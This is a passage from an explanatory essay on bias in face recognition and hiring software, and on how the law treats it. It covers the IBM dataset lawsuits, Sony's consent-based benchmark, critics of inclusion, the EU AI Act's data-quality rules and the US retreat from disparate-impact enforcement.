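IBM replied that it had restricted the dataset to verified researchers and that people could opt out, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). West worried about "mission creep", in which people give permission for one purpose and companies use it for another. Nvidia, whose face generator had learned from 70,000 Flickr photographs, responded to similar concerns with an online tool that let people check whether theirs were among them.

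### The lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data such as scans of face geometry. Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020, seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. They also sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst over their alleged use of the dataset.

A judge let most of the claims against IBM go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld as*. That case and the one against FaceFirst later ended by agreement, while Microsoft and Amazon won without a trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies*. Google got its case dismissed in 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint and Google later settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric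 Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Microsoft and described what two people did with the dataset after downloading it. A contractor wanted photographs for comparing face-recognition products, but rejected these because they were low quality and looked nothing like passport pictures. An intern needed several photographs of the same person, and gave up after about half an hour because the dataset didn't have them. This gap matters for the data explanation because face-recognition networks learn from many photographs of each person. IBM's dataset could not have trained one in the usual way, however diverse its faces were.

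The judge ruled that the Illinois privacy law did not apply because Microsoft's staff had downloaded and looked at the dataset in Washington and New York. He therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had needed the consent of the people photographed, and the settlements did not resolve that question either.

Few researchers seem to have benefited from Diversity in Faces. The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists two fairness studies that used it. One was Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment on private training, in which they deliberately made darker faces scarce.

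### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Sony AI took a different approach in November 2025 with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of photographs for testing software that analyses pictures of people. Sony AI paid the participants, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, and they received detailed information about the project and its risks before they agreed, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that they can also have their images removed on request.

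AllMind AI, a news service, reports that the benchmark has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries, and that the initial collection cost more than $750,000. That is about $73 per image. At that price, a set as big as IBM's would cost roughly $70 million, which helps explain why companies took faces from the internet. The service also reports that tests with the benchmark revealed disparities for older people and stereotyped associations.

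Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) blames bias on "the data used to build" AI systems. But FHIBE is a dataset for evaluating models, and a benchmark can reveal an accuracy gap without closing it. Evaluation also requires less data than training, which explains FHIBE's smaller size. Huber and colleagues trained their face network on about 300,000 images per group, but a few hundred people are enough to estimate an error rate. If a model errs on 10% of 500 people, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Comparisons between countries are much less certain because FHIBE has an average of only 24 people per country, which gives a margin of about 12 points at the same error rate.

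Consent is also easier to honour in a benchmark than in training data. If someone withdraws a photograph, later tests can leave it out, whereas a model already trained on it has to be retrained. A small, carefully collected dataset is therefore better suited to testing than to training. Ceccon and colleagues likewise advised developers to use scarce reliable records of a disadvantaged group for testing rather than training.

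### The argument against inclusion

Even perfect consent would not satisfy people who object to facial recognition systems themselves. Nabil Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, raised this objection in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), six months before Gender Shades appeared. He had heard Buolamwini talk about the white mask and sympathised, but asked whose interests it would serve if machines could reliably identify Black people.

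Hassein was concerned mainly with police use of face recognition. Half of American adults were already in a face database that law enforcement could search, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein, who wants to abolish the police and prisons, does not expect any technology controlled by the police to benefit Black people or hold officers to account. On this view, being hard to recognise gives some temporary protection. Hassein suggested that programmers work on ways to fool the software, and that people demand a ban on police use of such unreliable technology.

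Hassein also rejects diversity as a general answer to racism, arguing that Black politicians have not improved life for most Black people and that Black officers have been as likely as white ones to commit racist violence, so there is little reason to expect more from adding Black faces to a training set. Readers who don't share this view of the police can still accept the narrower claim that accuracy benefits only people who want the system's owner to identify them.

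*The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) criticizes the whole effort to make AI fair. It was written by Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University, and Helen Nissenbaum, who had co-written the 1996 paper that sorted biases by their origin. They complain that academics and companies have become obsessed with mathematical definitions of fairness, and that this has narrowed the imagination of lawyers, ethicists and journalists too.

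Powles and Nissenbaum object that bias is a social problem, so attempts to solve it by improving automation will always be inadequate and will obscure its causes. They also worry about what happens if those attempts succeed. If a face-recognition system works badly on women of colour, they write, trying to equalise representation "merely co-opts designers", a worry close to Hassein's. cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues* quotes the questions they would start with, including "Should we be building these systems at all?" and who gets to decide. They also want companies to be held accountable from outside, and the power to stop using systems whose social harms are too great.

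Collecting the data can harm people even if the finished system is harmless. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a project that solicited face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for $5 gift cards. The essay connects the project to "predatory inclusion", the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for supposedly inclusive programmes that do marginalised people more harm than good. These people were paid, as Sony's participants were, but a homeless person's acceptance of $5 is weak evidence of free consent.

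### Wrong matches and the effect of audits

Hassein's argument about protection works for only some errors. A camera that does not detect a face, or a search that misses a true match, may protect someone from the police, but a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. Leaving Black people out of the training data does not remove them from the gallery that police search, and by Hassein's own figure a large part of the population was already in such a gallery. In its laboratory test, the British police software almost always found Black people who were in the gallery, but it wrongly matched Black people far more often than white people.

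By March 2026, false face matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition software to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. People who are misidentified have a strong interest in fewer errors, whatever they think of the police.

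An invented example shows why both sides can be right about the same improvement. Cameras scan 10,000 people at a demonstration, and the police have photographs of 500 of them. The old software correctly identifies 60% of the 500 and wrongly matches 1% of the other 9,500. A retrained version identifies 99% and wrongly matches 0.1%. False matches fall from 95 to about 10, and correct identifications rise from 300 to 495. Whether the rise in correct identifications is good depends on what the police do with the names, which accuracy measures don't include.

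Defenders of accuracy research can also point out that it has helped to stop some systems. US regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years, and noted that false positives were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM announced that it would no longer develop or sell face recognition. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* traces that decision partly to Gender Shades. Deborah Raji, who worked on the second audit, welcomed IBM's decision because it would make regulation easier, and warned that police could easily use the technology in ways that endangered communities of colour. She evidently didn't think that measuring a system's errors committed her to building a better one.

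IBM may have given up little by leaving face recognition. According to Consumer Reports, its business trailed its competitors', and some critics called the exit good public relations. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies the technology, replied that the exit still put pressure on other companies. IBM had also responded to the audit by compiling data on a million faces, the kind of attempt to equalise representation that Powles and Nissenbaum criticised. The British government likewise responded to bias in its police software by buying a more accurate product. A campaign that objects to a system only because it is inaccurate loses its argument when the accuracy improves. Hassein's call for a ban has this weakness where it relies on the technology being unreliable, though the rest of the essay does not depend on that.

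Powles and Nissenbaum are less convincing when they say that technical repairs will always be inadequate. In a test, the hospital score's vendor greatly reduced the score's racial disparity. Sick patients would have had good reason to want that repair, even though it did not address the root cause, unequal access to medical care.

Hassein's main argument hardly applies in medicine, because nobody gains privacy from a wrong oxygen reading or a missed melanoma. Apple faced a lawsuit in December 2022 over claims that its watch measured blood oxygen less well on darker skin, according to the University at Buffalo (2024). Some dermatology models improved after researchers trained them on more varied images. The objections to collecting images still apply, perhaps more strongly, since a photograph of a skin disease reveals more than a picture from a party and a hospital patient may find it hard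 to refuse.

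## Data quality in the EU AI Act and disparate impact in US law

Companies have mostly decided for themselves whose data to collect. The European Union's AI Act will limit that choice by setting quality requirements for the data used to develop certain systems. American disparate-impact law instead considers whether a practice's results fall unequally on protected groups, and sets no requirements for the data. If unequal accuracy came entirely from the data, the European approach would be enough on its own, because good data would produce equal accuracy. The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law.

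### The clauses of Article 10

Article 10 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some have sensitive uses listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), such as biometrics, hiring and credit scoring. Others are products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Article 10 will therefore usually cover software that screens résumés, searches police photographs or diagnoses skin cancer, but not a free picture-sharpening tool like PULSE.

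The duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 covers training data, test data and validation data, which developers use to choose between candidate models. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to manage these datasets in a way that suits the system's purpose, with attention to:

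- (a) design choices
- (b) how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- (c) preparation, such as labelling and cleaning
- (d) assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available
- (f) possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination
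- (g) appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- (h) gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and how to fill them

This list covers more than underrepresentation. Point (d) would have required the developer of the American hospital score to state its assumption that health spending is a measure of health need, and a regulator could then have questioned that assumption. Although the clause requires providers to formulate their assumptions, it is less clear that the assumptions have to be right.

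Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Commission's non-binding summary omits "to the best extent possible" and says that the data must be free of errors, a standard that hardly any large dataset meets. The paragraph does not require groups to be equally represented, and a representative dataset may still contain too few members of a small group for a model to learn from. A regulator could argue that such a dataset lacks appropriate statistical properties, but the text sets no minimum number.

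Paragraph 4 requires providers to consider the place and setting of use, so data from Sweden may not be enough for a system meant for Portugal. For high-risk systems that do not learn from examples, paragraph 6 applies the rules only to the test data.

### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider can't easily check for bias against a group without knowing who belongs to it. EU data-protection law generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to check. The original Act created an exception in Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) discusses. The July 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a.

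Under *Article 4a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider of a high-risk system may process such data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must restrict reuse of the data, control and document access, not share the data with other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

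The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justify this extension on the grounds that harmful bias can also come from how people use a system, or from tools outside the high-risk class. Under Article 4a, the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias.

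Two of the safeguards may hinder good testing. If a provider deletes the ethnic data after one correction, it may need to collect them again to check whether the gap has returned. The ban on access by other parties could also make an independent audit difficult. Providers could instead recruit people who explicitly consent, as Sony did for its benchmark. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that a non-discriminatory system may not be possible even when a developer can use data on ethnicity.

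### Dates and missing standards

None of the Article 10 duties apply yet. The amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national oversight bodies were late:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
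| Already in use, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The rule in the third row gives companies a reason not to redesign a model, even to make it fairer. A company that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 could stay outside Article 10 as long as it leaves the design alone, but a substantial redesign could bring the model under the rules.

Companies that follow an official European standard can generally presume they comply with the requirements it covers, so the standards will largely determine what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the quality management standard as published and the standards for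 datasets and bias as still in development.

The draft standard on datasets will define ways to measure representativeness, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The draft on bias also covers bias from the design of algorithms, which the training-data explanation leaves out. But StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the draft's subject as bias that is unwanted by the provider and the user "according to their specification". If the final version keeps that wording, a company may have considerable freedom to decide which gaps count as bias. *Standardised bias* questions whether standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights.

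### Complying with Article 10 despite an accuracy gap

A provider could probably satisfy Article 10 and still sell a system with a large accuracy gap. The face network that Huber and colleagues trained on equal shares of four groups was still more accurate on Caucasian pairs than on African ones. Equal shares of correctly labelled faces would be hard to fault under paragraph 3. The match threshold is a clearer case because changing it can alter error rates without any change in the training data. In the laboratory test of the British police software, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% at one threshold and zero at a higher one. Britain is outside the EU, but a European provider could face the same choice of threshold.

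The best counterargument relies on points (f) and (g). A provider that examines its test data properly should discover such a gap, and raising the threshold might count as an appropriate measure to reduce it. This reading is possible, but both points are about managing datasets, and neither limits how large a gap may be.

Other parts of the Act and older EU laws partly make up for this, so the European approach depends less on data quality than Article 10 alone suggests. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires instructions that, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for specific groups, so a buyer might learn about the gap. The older laws prohibit indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so a system with lawful data could still produce unlawful results when an employer uses it.

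US disparate-impact law can also fail to cover a gap in accuracy. If software selects men and women at equal rates but is much less accurate for women, the qualified women it rejects would have trouble showing a disparate impact, which is the first step of a claim.

### The retreat of the federal agencies

On 23 April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever possible. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directed all agencies to give enforcement low priority. It gave the Attorney General, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and the agencies responsible for credit and housing 45 days to review their pending cases. It also ordered a review of existing court settlements and injunctions, and of state laws that impose this kind of liability.

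In September, the EEOC told staff to close nearly all pending charges that relied only on disparate impact by the end of the month and to send the workers letters allowing them to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). A worker then has 90 days to file a case in federal court. The agency's statisticians and labour economists who worked on such claims were the people best placed to analyse a hiring model. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has cut many of them and has also withdrawn its 2022 guidance on AI and disability discrimination.

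Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those run by many hospitals, universities and police forces. In December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed the department's ban on methods that have the effect of discriminating and left only the ban on intentional discrimination. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made a similar change to its own rules in June.

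These changes matter more than they would under Title VII, the employment law. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. Only the government could enforce them, so when a department repeals its rule, private individuals cannot take over enforcement.

The Justice Department issued its rule without inviting public comment. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* also finds the rule in tension with guidance the Attorney General issued five months earlier, which recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of criteria that appear neutral. In the new rule, the department cites the cost of that kind of analysis as a reason to abolish disparate-impact liability.

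### Title VII and the case against Workday

A president cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, and courts have also recognised disparate impact under housing law. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) notes that workers can still use the theory in private lawsuits, since neither the order nor the EEOC's memo changes the case law. But a worker without the agency's help has to pay for lawyers and statisticians, and may find it hard to get information about a vendor's model.

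The best-known private case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, once within an hour in the middle of the night. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

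In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Mobley had alleged that the tools learned from biased training data, and the judge counted both this and his record of rejections in his favour. The data explanation can help a plaintiff at the start of a case, even though a disparate-impact claim doesn't depend on any particular cause.

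In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims about age, but their decisions do not bind the court in California. In the 2024 and 2025 rulings, the judge decided whom applicants may sue and on whose behalf, but not whether the software discriminates.

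### Ricci v. DeStefano and correction by group

An employer that finds a disparate impact may want to correct it, but a correction that depends on race or sex can itself be disparate treatment. The leading example has nothing to do with software. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. These were the results for the rank of lieutenant:

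| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass rate | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The Black pass rate was 54% of the white one, well below the four-fifths guideline. The ten highest-scoring candidates, the only ones eligible for the eight vacancies, were all white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. The Court held that an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Unequal pass rates were not enough, because the exams might have been job-related and the city had no strong evidence of a better alternative.

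An employer that re-ranks applicants by race after a model has scored them would be in much the same position as New Haven. Separate thresholds are riskier still, because Title VII has since 1991 expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, and a court might well treat a model's score as such a test. That would rule out the simplest way to equalise two groups' error rates in hiring.

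Changes made before anyone applies look legally safer. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of all races a fair opportunity. Nobody loses a promotion already earned when a developer collects more records or drops a poorly chosen target. But the Justice Department now objects to pressure on organisations to consider race in advance, so a hostile regulator may still object to these changes.

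### Cofone on data and Kim on outcomes

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (2019), law professor Ignacio Cofone argues that the best response to this conflict is to change the training data. He says that deleting race or sex from the records rarely helps, because other features act as proxies for group membership, and that leaving the data alone preserves the inequality they contain. He therefore wants developers to alter the data to look as they would without structural inequality.

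An invented example shows one way to do this. An employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and its managers rated 600 of the men and 400 of the women as good. The developer thinks the managers underrated women. Before training, the developer gives each well-rated woman and each badly rated man a weight of 1.25, and everyone else a weight of 0.83. Good ratings now make up half the total weight for each sex, and the model can learn from the weighted records without receiving an applicant's sex.

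Reweighting brings the model's predictions closer to employees' true performance if the managers were prejudiced, but distorts them if the difference in performance was real. The developer cannot tell which from the ratings alone. A court might also still call the method disparate treatment, because the weights depend on each past employee's sex. In the method's favour, the developer reweights the data before anyone applies for a job, and then uses the same model and threshold for every applicant.

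Cofone accepts that the altered sample would not represent the real pool. This is hard to reconcile with Article 10, which requires representative data. A European provider could reply that the article also requires it to reduce bias, and that past ratings are full of errors, but it would have to explain why its corrected data describe applicants better than the original records.

In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim, also a law professor, argues for concentrating on what a model does to workers. She uses the term "classification bias" for sorting or scoring people in ways that worsen inequality by race, sex or another protected characteristic, and she reads Title VII as directly forbidding it. Barocas and Selbst expected employers to win whenever a model predicted something relevant to the job. Kim considers that defence close to circular, because a model built by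 searching for correlations with job performance is bound to be correlated with it. She thinks a court should ask what the correlation means, and whether it reflects a cause that gives a reliable basis for predicting how someone will work.

Kim's approach covers more sources of unequal treatment, because a biased outcome can come from a threshold, a target or a design choice as well as from data. Under it, an employer could not defend itself merely by showing that its dataset was complete. But the approach usually works after the harm, and only if somebody notices and sues. Kim recognises that a law based on liability has limits. Cofone's remedy works in advance, but it depends on a developer's guess about what fair data would look like.

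### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

Opponents of disparate-impact liability have their strongest legal argument under Title VI. The Supreme Court has held that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination, and Congress has never amended it to cover disparate impact. The Justice Department therefore argues that an agency cannot ban by regulation what the statute allows. This argument does not work for Title VII, because Congress amended that statute to cover disparate impact.

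More broadly, opponents argue that the threat of lawsuits makes employers count people by race and adjust decisions until the numbers look right, which is the kind of discrimination the law was meant to prevent. New Haven did something close to this. In his order, Trump adds that employers give up useful tests, so applicants lose the chance to be matched with suitable jobs. The opponents have some statistical support, since even perfect predictions can lead to unequal selection rates.

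But the order also describes the liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. That is wrong about Title VII, which lets an employer defend a practice as job-related and necessary. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, replied with *Trump's Executive Order*, whose subtitle accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

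Supporters have a particularly strong argument where software makes the decisions. A model has no intentions, and its developers may never have thought about race, so a law that forbids only intentional discrimination will seldom apply. The hospital score, for example, did not use race, and there is no evidence that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients. In the vendor's test, changing the score's target removed most of the disparity. Searching for a less discriminatory alternative can uncover repairs like this, which involve no quotas or separate treatment of patients by race. A company has less reason to look for such repairs if it faces no liability for unequal results.

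Colorado tried to combine the two approaches. Its 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Developers also had to document their training data and how they checked it for bias. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. In August 2025, after talks on a rewrite failed, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow another attempt.

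In December 2025, Trump issued a second order, against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's, warning that it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal impacts. That objection would be fair if the records were accurate and measured the right thing. But if managers had underrated women, a model trained on their unadjusted ratings would itself produce false results.
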